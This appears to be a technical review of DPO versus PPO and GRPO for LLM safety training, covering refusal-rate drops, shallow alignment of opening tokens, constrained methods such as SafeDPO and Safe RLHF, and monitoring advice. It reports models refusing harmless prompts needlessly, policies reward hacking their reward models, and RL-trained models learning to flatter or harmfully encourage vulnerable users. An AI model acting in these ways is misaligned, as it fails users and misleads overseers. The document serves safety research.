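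But a better verifier can't explain the whole gap. The preference model also labelled the shuffled pairs, so offline training received its judgements on the same responses and still did worse. Likewise, Lanchantin and colleagues used the same answer checker for offline and online DPO on mathematics. In these experiments the verifier helps because it can label new responses as the policy changes. Accuracy on stored pairs is also a poor guide to how well a policy writes, since the online policies classified fewer than half of the stored pairs correctly but wrote better responses than the offline policies.

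### How much of the gap closes

On dialogue, Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO closed about 63% of the reward gap between ordinary DPO and PPO. In the later experiments on Llama 3.1, online DPO closed all of the gap to GRPO on Math500, NuminaMath and AlpacaEval, sometimes scoring higher than GRPO, and closed about 76% of it on Arena-Hard. Data freshness therefore accounts for most or all of the difference in these tests.

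The remaining difference doesn't consistently favour either loss. Xu and colleagues found that PPO outperformed iterative DPO, while Tajwar and colleagues found that on-policy DPO outperformed PPO. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments, GRPO beat online DPO in only one of four combinations of benchmark and judge. On mathematics, the two methods differed by less than one point on Math500 and NuminaMath. Neither training DPO on every pairing of right and wrong answers nor adding the GRPO loss to DPO made a substantial difference to the mathematics results.

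With fresh samples, DPO needs a reward model or a checker, as PPO does, and the model being trained can exploit errors in either. In the chat experiments, responses grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. DPO still does not need a value function, and if it refreshes its samples only occasionally, many machines can generate responses in parallel while training continues.

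Code remains the clearest exception, since iterative DPO scored below the supervised model on APPS at every model size. This may be because Xu and colleagues' pairs included solutions the model did not write. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped any mathematics problem for which the model's samples were all right or all wrong, so both responses in every pair came from the model. Repeating the APPS comparison with that rule would show whether the loss or the outside solutions caused DPO to fail.

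## What happens when each method is used to train refusals?

DPO can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, even when the training is meant only to teach refusal. The risk is greatest when the preference pairs compare two refusals rather than a refusal and a harmful answer. In a comparison on safety data, PPO and an iterative form of DPO both produced almost no unsafe answers, and PPO's answers were more helpful. But PPO also has weaknesses, and both methods may teach a model little beyond how to begin a refusal.

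### A training run that reduced refusals

One experiment in *Unintentional Unalignment* used DPO to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a dataset for testing refusals. Both models already refused most of these requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model called PairRM chose between them. The models were trained on 85% of the pairs and tested on the rest.

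On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on the test prompts were similar. After training, the models complied with some requests that they had refused twice when generating the data. The common trade-off between refusals and helpfulness doesn't explain the drops, because nothing in this training was meant to preserve helpfulness. A bias in PairRM doesn't explain them either, because breaking ties at random had much the same effect.

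For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO weights every pair equally at the start of training, so most of the initial signal was about which refusal was better. Little of it was about whether to refuse, because few pairs contained one refusal and one non-refusal. As a rough calculation, if each of Llama's sampled responses had a 74.4% chance of being a refusal, and more than 70% of pairs contained two refusals, then fewer than 9% of pairs were mixed and more than 21% contained two non-refusals. For Gemma, the same calculation puts the share of mixed pairs below 21%.

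Likelihood displacement is most likely when the two responses in a pair are similar, and here the lost probability went to harmful answers. The researchers also trained the models on only the pairs with two refusals and, separately, on only the pairs with two non-refusals. Refusal rates dropped in both cases, as they had with the full dataset. The drop is less surprising for the non-refusal pairs, because the chosen response in each one complies with the request. The models trained on refusal pairs became more compliant even though every response in their training data was a refusal.

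The starting model wrote all of these pairs, so sampling from the model isn't enough to prevent the problem. The pairs stayed fixed during training. Fresh samples might have helped, because the judge would have marked any new harmful answers as rejected.

The researchers didn't run PPO, and the result would have depended on the reward. If every refusal earned 1 and every non-refusal 0, two refusals to the same prompt would have the same advantage, so the update would not depend on how they were worded. A reward model that also scored wording would make wording affect the update. GRPO could magnify that effect, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

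### Preventing the drop

The researchers tried three remedies, and all of them prevented the fall in refusals:

- They added a supervised loss on the chosen responses to the DPO loss.
- They replaced the pairs with SORRY-Bench's "gold" responses, which came from a varied set of base and safety-trained models and had human labels.
- They kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the least similar hidden vectors, as measured by the length-normalised CHES score.

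Filtering raised refusal rates more than the supervised loss did. This may be because some pairs in the data contained two non-refusals. On those pairs, the supervised loss makes a harmful answer more likely, and by the calculation above, they made up more than a fifth of Llama's data.

The filter mostly sorted pairs by type. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each, so the lowest-scoring 5% contained a larger share of these mixed pairs. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell when the researchers kept more. This fits the estimate that mixed pairs were scarce. Discarding 95% of the data also means less training, which could explain why refusal rates didn't fall but not why they rose. A simpler filter would discard every pair in which the judge gave both responses the same label. Comparing the two filters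 would show how much the hidden vectors add.

DPO made the chosen responses more likely and didn't reduce refusals, even though the gold responses came from other models. On general tasks, training on fresh samples from the policy usually works better than training on stored text. For refusals, the contrast between the two responses in a pair seems to matter more than which model wrote them.

### DPO and PPO on the same safety data

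Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They combined the labels into one preference: if both responses were safe, they preferred the more helpful one, and otherwise the safer one. They started with Llama 2 7B after supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Some runs had an extra supervised stage on SafeRLHF's safe responses.

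| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model (Alpaca) | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after the extra supervised stage | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
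| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after the extra supervised stage | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Automatic judges produced both scores. Helpfulness is relative to Beaver, the model released with the dataset.

Removing pairs whose responses had the same safety label raised DPO's safety rate by 24 points. This agrees with the SORRY-Bench result, although a safe answer isn't always a refusal. Removing the pairs with two safe responses also removed every comparison that rewarded helpfulness, and the helpfulness score dropped by more than 5 points.

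In their main comparison, Xu and colleagues use this heavily filtered run to represent DPO. The helpfulness gap between it and PPO is therefore partly due to different training data, unless PPO's reward model was also trained without those comparisons. It is fairer to compare the DPO and PPO runs that both started from the extra supervised stage and kept their helpfulness labels. PPO still did better, with 99.6% safe answers against DPO's 80.8%, and a helpfulness score of 4.47 against 2.46.

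Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety, so training on self-generated pairs helped here, although it did harm on SORRY-Bench. One likely reason is that the supervised model in the main comparison gave safe answers only 52.1% of the time, so more of its pairs could contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one. Iterative DPO's low helpfulness is harder to explain, since it could learn from a reward model, like PPO. Results were similar on the original Llama 7B, where iterative DPO reached 100% safety with a helpfulness score of −2.79, and PPO reached 98.6% safety with a score of 0.66.

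Ivison and colleagues' comparison gives a little more evidence in PPO's favour. PPO's 1.2-point lead on the Chatbot Arena data came entirely from safety, one of the six categories averaged, which implies a lead of about 7 points or more there. This result comes from only one of five datasets, though, and both comparisons date from 2024.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate on harmful prompts, so researchers also test harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *DOG-DPO* (2026) uses 250 safe prompts from a test called XSTest and counts a partial refusal as half a refusal. Xu and colleagues' helpfulness scores may reflect needless refusals but don't measure them separately.

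Needless refusals are common after DPO. In *CompassDPO* (2026), all the safety-trained models, including the one trained with standard DPO, often refused the difficult harmless prompts in OR-Bench, another test of this kind. The model trained with the paper's own variant of DPO refused more of them than the standard DPO model did. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) attributes the problem to where these prompts lie in the model's internal representations, which is on the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. Training the model to refuse harmful prompts near that boundary also makes it more likely to refuse the harmless ones there.

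DPO can also weaken refusals when it trains on data that have little to do with safety. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) measures this with general chat preferences from Chatbot Arena, using two versions of a model that differed in the last part of their pretraining. During DPO, the refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by 9.1 percentage points for the version with web text in that stage and by 6.8 for the version with safety-related text. For the web-text version, the drop ranged from 1.6 points on AdvBench to 15.5 on XSTest's unsafe prompts. With a lower DPO learning rate, both versions had over-refusal scores slightly above 50 on OR-Bench's hard prompts, so models of this kind can refuse too few harmful prompts and too many harmless ones.

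In other training pipelines, refusals increase. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) finds that a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model refused culturally sensitive questions more often after supervised fine-tuning, even more often after DPO (18.6%), and most often in its final form. The answers it did give became more accurate, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. DPO's effect on refusals evidently depends on the preferences in its data.

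Refusal rates are also harder to interpret when developers want something other than a refusal. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained o3 to refuse but trained GPT-5 Thinking to give safe completions, an approach that focuses on the safety of the output. Such a model may answer the harmless part of a request, so a lower refusal rate doesn't by itself mean it is less safe.

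### Why the first few tokens may change most

The opening words of an answer usually show whether it is a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues found in 2025 that safety training changes a model's predictions mainly for these opening words. If a harmful answer has already begun, the model often continues it.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that the KL divergence between a safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B model and its base model was about 1.8 at the start of a response and about 0.5 later on. They argue that supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF all change later tokens less because those tokens have longer chains of dependence, which weaken the gradient. That explanation is doubtful for a transformer, where the prediction at every position passes through the same number of layers. The measurement also can't show that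 PPO has the same effect, since developers trained the Llama 3 Instruct models with DPO.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a different explanation for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Once a response has begun "I'm sorry, but", even a model without safety training can predict much of the rest. Tokens that the model already predicts well have small gradients, so training mostly changes the opening. Formally, they assume that after some position $t_c$ the base model gives each next token in the training responses a probability above $1-\epsilon$. The gradient of the next-token probabilities at those positions is then smaller than

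$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where $C$ limits how strongly the logits depend on the parameters. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the limit is about $0.14\,C$.

Real predictions are much less certain than this. Lyu and colleagues tested the assumption on 256 harmful instructions with two Llama base models. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but they describe values around 0.5 as already high for ordinary text. At 0.5, the formula gives a limit of $C$, which is weaker than a limit that holds for any softmax. The gradient of a token's log probability with respect to the logits has a length of at least one minus the token's probability, so an average probability of 0.5 implies an average length of at least 0.5. A response has far more late tokens than early ones, so the combined gradient of the late tokens may still be large.

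DPO's negative learning also works against the assumption. Positive learning makes a predictable refusal even more predictable, which shrinks its gradient, but negative learning makes the later tokens of a harmful answer less predictable, so their gradients grow, at least until the loss weight falls. Lyu and colleagues prove that later positions stay close to the base model over many training steps, but their proof relies on limiting the total change in the parameters. They don't show that training strong enough to change the opening stays within that limit, so their argument makes early concentration plausible for DPO but doesn't prove it.

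### Does PPO avoid this?

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses an objective that penalises expected harm and KL divergence from a base model. This is the objective that PPO pursues, with harm as a negative reward. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished response, given the tokens up to position $t$. For a fixed prompt, the gradient of expected harm is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

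The covariance is over the possible tokens at position $t$. If all of them lead to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and that position contributes nothing to the gradient. "Harm horizon" is Young's term for the point after which the harm can't change.

Suppose a policy begins to comply in 40% of its samples. Of these, 95% are harmful, and in the other 5% the next choice turns the answer into a refusal. The opening accounts for about 0.217 of the variance in harm, about 11 times as much as the next choice, which accounts for about 0.019. Young's upper limit on the gradient grows with the square root of this variance, so the limit is about 3.4 times as high for the opening as for the next choice. If the policy never changed course after beginning to comply, the gradient at the next choice would be exactly zero, because the samples would include no recoveries for PPO to reward.

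PPO doesn't avoid the problem, and offline DPO may have a stronger signal than PPO at late positions. When DPO trains on a refusal and a harmful answer, it pushes down every token of the harmful answer, including those after the harm is certain. But lowering the probability of a harmful sentence doesn't teach the model to stop and refuse, since the probability can move to another harmful sentence.

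In practice, PPO does push on late tokens. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) points out that with a single reward at the end of a response, most tokens have advantages with the same sign if the value function's predictions are much smaller than the reward. An update then reinforces or suppresses nearly the whole response. For tokens beyond the harm horizon, these pushes average out over many samples, so they add noise without teaching the model to recover. The predictions are also less likely to be that small once the value function has learned to predict the reward.

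Young treats the harm score as known and fixed, but PPO normally uses a learned reward model, which may depend mostly on how a response begins. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies on shortened responses and found that the information separating chosen from rejected responses is often concentrated in the early tokens. A reward model that relies on those tokens could miss harm that appears later.

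Young's result is about the gradient of the harm term. Training on the opening can still change later predictions, because all positions share parameters. Young proves that such changes are uncorrelated with expected harm, so later text may differ in style from the base model's without being any safer.

Training on partly written harmful answers lets the model learn at later positions. Young proposes penalizing the model whenever it fails to turn back toward a refusal after such an opening. In theory, with a penalty strength of 3 and no discount for later positions, the best policy would raise a 1% chance of turning back to about 17%. Lyu and colleagues tested a related idea with supervised fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B-Chat. After ordinary refusal training, the model gave harmful answers to 80.4% of test prompts when the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer were already written. After training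 on refusals that followed such openings, the rate was 9.0%. Both runs used a supervised loss, so the improvement came from the data. PPO could use the same openings by sampling only the rest of each answer.

### Rare harms and flawed rewards

Because PPO learns only from the policy's own samples, it can miss rare harms. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a batch of 512 responses contains it only about 5% of the time, but it would appear about 100 times in a million uses. Offline DPO can train on such an answer if its dataset contains one. A harmful answer may also be rare on the training prompts but common on other kinds of prompts, and PPO's samples would not show this.

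Errors in the reward model can lead PPO to train a policy that complies with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. If the reward model fails to detect harm in an unusual format, PPO raises the probability of that format whenever the policy produces it. If the reward model scores a polite refusal of a harmless question above the policy's average response, PPO makes needless refusals more common. Both DPO and PPO's reward model depend on preference labels, so mistaken or deliberately corrupted labels can weaken safety training with either method.

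The policy's limited sampling can also protect it from errors in the reward model. If the reward model overrates a harmful answer, PPO can't reinforce it until the policy produces it. A model with good safety training might therefore stay safe for some time, even with a reward model that favours harmful answers.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO, not PPO. They used three simulated environments, in which a second language model predicted how satisfied the user would be. Half of the users could be satisfied by harmful encouragement or agreement, and the other half wanted sound advice or balance. A model could also earn reward from the first group safely, such as by asking questions in the two advice environments. Plain refusals lowered the reward in all three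 environments.

The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated the vulnerable users than the other users. The table shows how this gap correlated with model size and with scores on two safety benchmarks, where higher scores mean safer behaviour.

| Environment | Harmful behaviour | Model size | Jailbreak benchmark | Sycophancy benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | Encouraging an existing problem, such as drug use | −0.84 | −0.09 | +0.31 |
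| Action Advice | Encouraging a harmful act that is new to the user | +0.81 | +0.07 | −0.87 |
| Political questions | Echoing the user's politics | +0.72 | +0.21 | −0.57 |

Larger models did less harm in Therapy Talk and more in the other two environments. To find out why, the researchers changed Action Advice step by step to resemble Therapy Talk. Telling the model it was a therapist alone removed the positive correlation between size and harm. The correlation came close to the one in Therapy Talk only after they also described the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style between the two groups of users. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit signs of risk but are also better at noticing and exploiting subtle ones.

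Safety training accounted for much of the protection in Therapy Talk. After training, two base models with about 7 billion parameters were about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models the same size as the base models showed little or no harmful exploitation. This supports the idea that safety training keeps harmful answers out of the samples, although chat models also differ from base models in other ways.

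Run length may also have mattered. Each run used about 300 prompts from vulnerable users, with five responses to each. A harmful strategy with a probability of 1% would appear in about 15 of these groups, while one at 0.01% would probably never appear. A longer run would give the policy more chances to sample the rarer strategy. Eshuijs and colleagues also claim that off-policy training bypasses this protection. That is plausible, since a stored dataset can contain harmful answers that the model would never write. But the comparison of base and chat models doesn't test this claim, because both kinds trained on their own samples.

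Tests before training would have given little warning. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no gap between the two groups of users in Therapy Talk. Halfway through training, the 4-billion-parameter model's gap began to widen sharply, and it ended larger than the gaps of the two smallest Qwen models.

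## How should one choose a method for a safety-training task?

The choice depends mostly on whether a reward model or judge can reliably tell safe answers from harmful ones, and on whether the model still produces the harmful behaviour when developers sample from it. If both are true, training on fresh samples with PPO, GRPO or online DPO is usually better. If either is false, offline DPO on carefully selected pairs is more practical.

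| Condition | What it favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable reward model or judge exists | PPO, GRPO or online DPO | Good on chat and mathematics, thinner on safety data |
| The model still produces the harmful behaviour | PPO, GRPO or online DPO | Mostly theory, with few direct tests |
| Most pairs contain two similar responses | Filtering the pairs before any DPO | Direct experiments, but on only two small models |
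| Many labels are wrong | Neither method clearly | Theory and tests of DPO-type losses, without PPO |
| Computing power is scarce | Offline DPO | Strong |

### Is there a trustworthy judge?

PPO raises the probability of responses that its reward model scores too highly, and so does online DPO if the reward model labels its preference pairs. *Suan* (2026) lists this problem, known as reward hacking, among the limitations of RLHF.

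In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model with Safe RLHF, which uses PPO with separate scores for helpfulness and harm. They then compared six models using a reward model nearly identical to the one from training. On a scale from 0 (the least helpful model) to 10 (the most helpful), Safe RLHF got 10 and their own method, SafeDPO, got 1.3. Safe RLHF's lead disappeared when independent evaluators scored the same models.

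Developers can check a judge before training by asking people to label a few hundred of the model's current answers and comparing their labels with the judge's. The sample should include harmful answers that open politely and refusals of harmless questions, since misjudging these would train the model to refuse superficially or needlessly. A different judge should score the finished model.

### Does the model still produce the harmful behaviour?

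PPO and GRPO can only suppress harmful answers that the policy samples. If the model complies with a type of harmful request 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight samples contain a harmful answer, and the model learns nothing about that harm from most of the computation.

A model that gives no harmful answers in 1,000 samples could still have a true rate as high as about 0.3%, and the test prompts may be too easy. Developers should look for prompts that draw out harmful answers before deciding that these are too rare for PPO to learn from. Offline DPO can use harmful answers from other sources, but lowering the probability of text that the model would almost never write risks the squeezing effect.

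### How different are the two responses?

The simplest check is to label every response as safe or harmful and count the pairs that contain one of each. If most pairs contain two refusals, developers should filter the data or add a supervised loss on the chosen responses, because both prevented the drop in refusals in the SORRY-Bench experiment.

### How noisy are the labels?

Wrong labels can gain influence during DPO training. Once the model has learned to prefer refusals to harmful answers, a correctly labelled pair might have a log-ratio margin of 20, while a similar pair with reversed labels has a margin of −20. At $\beta = 0.1$, the wrong label then has about seven times the weight of the right one. PPO's reward model has the same weakness because its loss has the same form, but developers can inspect its scores before using them to train a policy.

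Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analysed random label errors in DPO and related losses. In their theorem, a model can still classify nearly all new pairs correctly if the share of wrong labels stays below

$$\frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $\gamma$ measures how tightly examples of the same kind cluster in the model's internal representations. Well-separated data can therefore tolerate many errors, while loosely clustered data need far more examples. Im and Li's experiments with Llama-3.1-8B support this pattern. But they measured how well the model ranks two responses, which doesn't show how safely it writes.

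They also cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. People probably agree more often on whether an answer is harmful than on which of two refusals is better, so keeping only mixed pairs may also remove many of the least reliable labels.

### How much computing power is available?

Offline DPO needs less compute than PPO, and adding safety constraints widens the gap. The Safe RLHF paper reported using eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, whereas almost all the experiments in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* ran on a single 96-gigabyte GPU. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) needed only one 40-gigabyte GPU, but its method relies on existing reward and cost models.

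### Separating helpfulness from harm

A detailed answer to a dangerous question can be both the more helpful response and the more harmful one. With a single preference label, the labeller has to decide which matters more. Constrained methods collect separate labels and set a limit on harm:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

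Here $r$ is helpfulness, $c$ is a cost that rises with harm, and $d$ is the highest average cost allowed.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model and a cost model on separate comparisons. It then turns the limit into a price, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - d)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

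Training alternates between improving the policy with PPO at the current $\lambda$ and updating $\lambda$, which rises if the running average of the cost is above the limit and falls if it is below. The two advantages combine as $(A_r - \lambda A_c)/(1+\lambda)$. For a token with a helpfulness advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 0.5, the result is 0.25 at $\lambda = 1$ and −0.2 at $\lambda = 4$, so the increase in $\lambda$ changes the push on that token from upward to downward.

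The limit applies only to the average cost. If 90% of answers have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is harmful. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a later method, HC-RLHF, replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence.

#### SafeDPO

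Kim and colleagues start from a stricter rule, under which every harmful answer should have a probability of zero. The optimal policy is then $\pi^*$ restricted to safe answers, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one. To approximate it with DPO, they take pairs ranked by helpfulness and change them as follows:

- If the chosen response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the chosen response is harmful and the rejected one is safe, the two switch places.
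- If both are harmful, the pair is dropped.

The method needs no reward model, cost model or fresh samples. An optional safety margin $\Delta$ changes the loss on mixed pairs to $-\log\sigma(\beta m - \Delta)$, where $m$ is the log-ratio margin.

Switching the labels seems to matter a great deal. On the SafeRLHF test prompts, SafeDPO with $\Delta = 10$ gave safe answers 97.2% of the time. When Kim and colleagues kept the same $\Delta$ but discarded every pair whose chosen response was harmful, the rate was 62.1%. The switched pairs let the model learn from harmful answers that labellers had found helpful.

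They also tested the models on XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones.

| Method | Refusals of harmless prompts | Safe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on harm labels | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO refused 31 harmless prompts, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF gave unsafe answers to 31 harmful prompts, while SafeDPO gave none. The better result depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

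Human raters judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers and 93.2% of Safe RLHF's to be safe, and about half of each to be helpful, on 100 questions from the SafeRLHF dataset. The comparison may be unfair to Safe RLHF, because Kim and colleagues cut its batch size to 8 to fit it in memory, and larger batches improved PPO in most of Xu and colleagues' code tests.

The size of $\Delta$ also needs care. Kim and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ doesn't change the optimum, but a larger $\Delta$ makes DPO keep widening the log-ratio margin for longer. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 10$, the weight on a mixed pair doesn't fall to half its maximum until the margin reaches 100, which leaves much more room for likelihood displacement. At $\Delta = 50$, the model became less helpful.

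*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit with a related loss on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. A penalty of 30 worked best among the values tested, which ranged from 5 to 50. At 40 and above, the model became less helpful without becoming safer.

#### Primal-dual DPO

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* keeps the limit on average cost but replaces PPO with two rounds of DPO. The first round trains a model $\pi_r$ on helpfulness labels. The second uses pairs of a safer response $y^s$ and a more harmful one $y^h$, with the loss

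$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^s \mid x)}{\pi_r(y^s \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^h \mid x)}{\pi_r(y^h \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The paper writes this loss with the original reference model, but that model cancels out, leaving ordinary DPO with the helpful model as the reference and $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. Penalizing harm more heavily, with a larger $\lambda$, therefore requires a larger margin. At $\beta = 0.1$, a cost difference of 1 corresponds to a margin of 10 when $\lambda = 1$ and 40 when $\lambda = 4$.

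In the full algorithm, people judge new samples, and $\lambda$ rises or falls with the estimated cost. The experiments either fixed $\lambda$ or replaced the people with an existing cost model, so the adaptive version also depends on a trustworthy judge.

The released Safe RLHF model scored better than primal-dual DPO on SafeRLHF prompts, both with the Beaver evaluators and with GPT-4. The GPT-4 result matters more because the Beaver evaluators also favoured Safe RLHF in Kim and colleagues' test.

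The adaptive version was very sensitive to the cost limit. Raising the limit from 1.4 to 1.6 increased the helpfulness score from −12.3 to 1.7 and reduced the harmlessness score from 2.5 to −5.6. The paper recommends a limit of 1.495 and presents the adaptive version as an improvement, but it lists scores of −10.0 for helpfulness and −3.0 for harmlessness at that limit. The version with $\lambda$ fixed at 3 did better on both with the same evaluators, scoring 0.1 and 10.6. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the fixed version is the safer choice.

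### Case 1: correcting a model that already refuses

A developer might have a model that refuses 97% of harmful prompts but often complies when a request is disguised as fiction. If the developer samples two answers to each of 2,000 harmful prompts, and every answer has a 97% chance of being a refusal, about 1,880 pairs will contain two refusals and only about 116 will contain one refusal and one harmful answer. Training on all of these pairs with DPO would repeat the conditions under which Llama and Gemma became more compliant.

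A better plan concentrates on the failures:

1. Sample many answers to the fictional requests and to paraphrases of them, and measure how often the model complies.
2. Keep only the pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer. If the model never refuses a prompt, write a refusal for it.
3. Add harmless requests for fiction, with a helpful answer as the chosen response and a refusal as the rejected one.
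4. Train briefly with DPO and a supervised loss on the chosen responses.

*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) gives some support for the last step. It trains a small patch for an existing model, using a safer model's answers as the chosen responses and the original model's answers as the rejected ones. Supervised fine-tuning alone produced fluent text but only small safety gains, while DPO alone made the model safer but worsened its writing. Fine-tuning followed by DPO produced text that was fluent and safe.

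With a good judge, GRPO or PPO on the same prompts is a reasonable alternative, since the model still produces the harmful answers. Xu and colleagues' results don't show which would work better here, because their starting models gave safe answers only about half the time.

### Case 2: a compliant model and a fixed set of pairs

Developers who have only a fixed dataset of preference pairs can still use PPO. They can train a reward model on the pairs and use it to score new answers, as Xu and colleagues did with a model that gave unsafe answers more than half the time. If a model often complies with harmful requests, PPO also has plenty of harmful samples to learn from.

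The choice depends mainly on whether the reward model accurately scores answers outside the dataset. Developers should hold back some preference pairs to test it and ask people to check its scores on new answers from the policy. If it passes and there is enough computing power, PPO or iterative DPO is the best-supported choice. PPO kept its answers more helpful in Xu and colleagues' tests.

If the reward model fails or sampling takes too much compute, developers can train offline instead. They should start with supervised fine-tuning on the safe responses, because this made the model safer after DPO in the same tests. They can then use SafeDPO's rules to choose which preference pairs to keep, switch or drop. They should start with no safety margin and increase it only if the model still complies with harmful requests too often.

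Pairs with two safe responses are harder to handle. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, dropping them made the DPO-trained model much safer but also much less helpful. A possible compromise is to drop pairs of refusals and keep pairs of helpful, safe answers, but this still needs testing.

Offline training can't teach the model about harms that are missing from the data. Sorting the pairs by type of harm before training would at least show which ones are missing.

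### What to monitor during training

A falling DPO loss can hide a model that is becoming less safe, so developers need measurements that the loss doesn't include.

| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Log probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, alongside the margin | The margin grows while the chosen responses become less likely |
| Refusal rate on held-out harmful prompts | It falls, or improves only on the training prompts |
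| Refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous | It rises |
| KL divergence from the reference model | It jumps, or keeps growing after refusal rates have levelled off |
| Sampled answers that people read in full | Incoherent text, stock phrases, or refusals that go on to comply |

A fall in the chosen responses' log probability may be harmless if the probability has moved to other good refusals. To find out where it moved, one has to sample new responses from the trained model.

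Held-out prompts matter because *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety training still overfits severely. The test sets also need to be large enough to detect small changes. With 500 prompts and a 90% refusal rate, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so a change of one or two points could be chance.

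Estimating the KL divergence also requires new samples. DPO code already computes log ratios for stored responses, but these don't measure the divergence. Measuring it at each token position would show whether training has changed only the opening words. For PPO and online DPO, a second judge should score some of the samples. If the training reward rises while the second judge's scores fall, that is a sign of reward hacking.

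### What developers use

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) names Llama 3 as an example of DPO in a large-scale pipeline and attributes DPO's rapid adoption to its lower training cost. The OLMo pipeline examined in *The Alignment Veto* uses supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then a final stage of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's account of safe completions focuses more on whether the model should aim for a refusal or a safe answer than on which algorithm to use.

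These accounts don't test DPO against PPO on the same safety data, so they are weak evidence that either method produces safer models than the other. A developer may choose DPO because it takes less compute, or add reinforcement learning to improve mathematics and coding. In a pipeline with both, the later stage could weaken the safety behavior learned in the earlier one, so developers should measure refusal rates after each stage.
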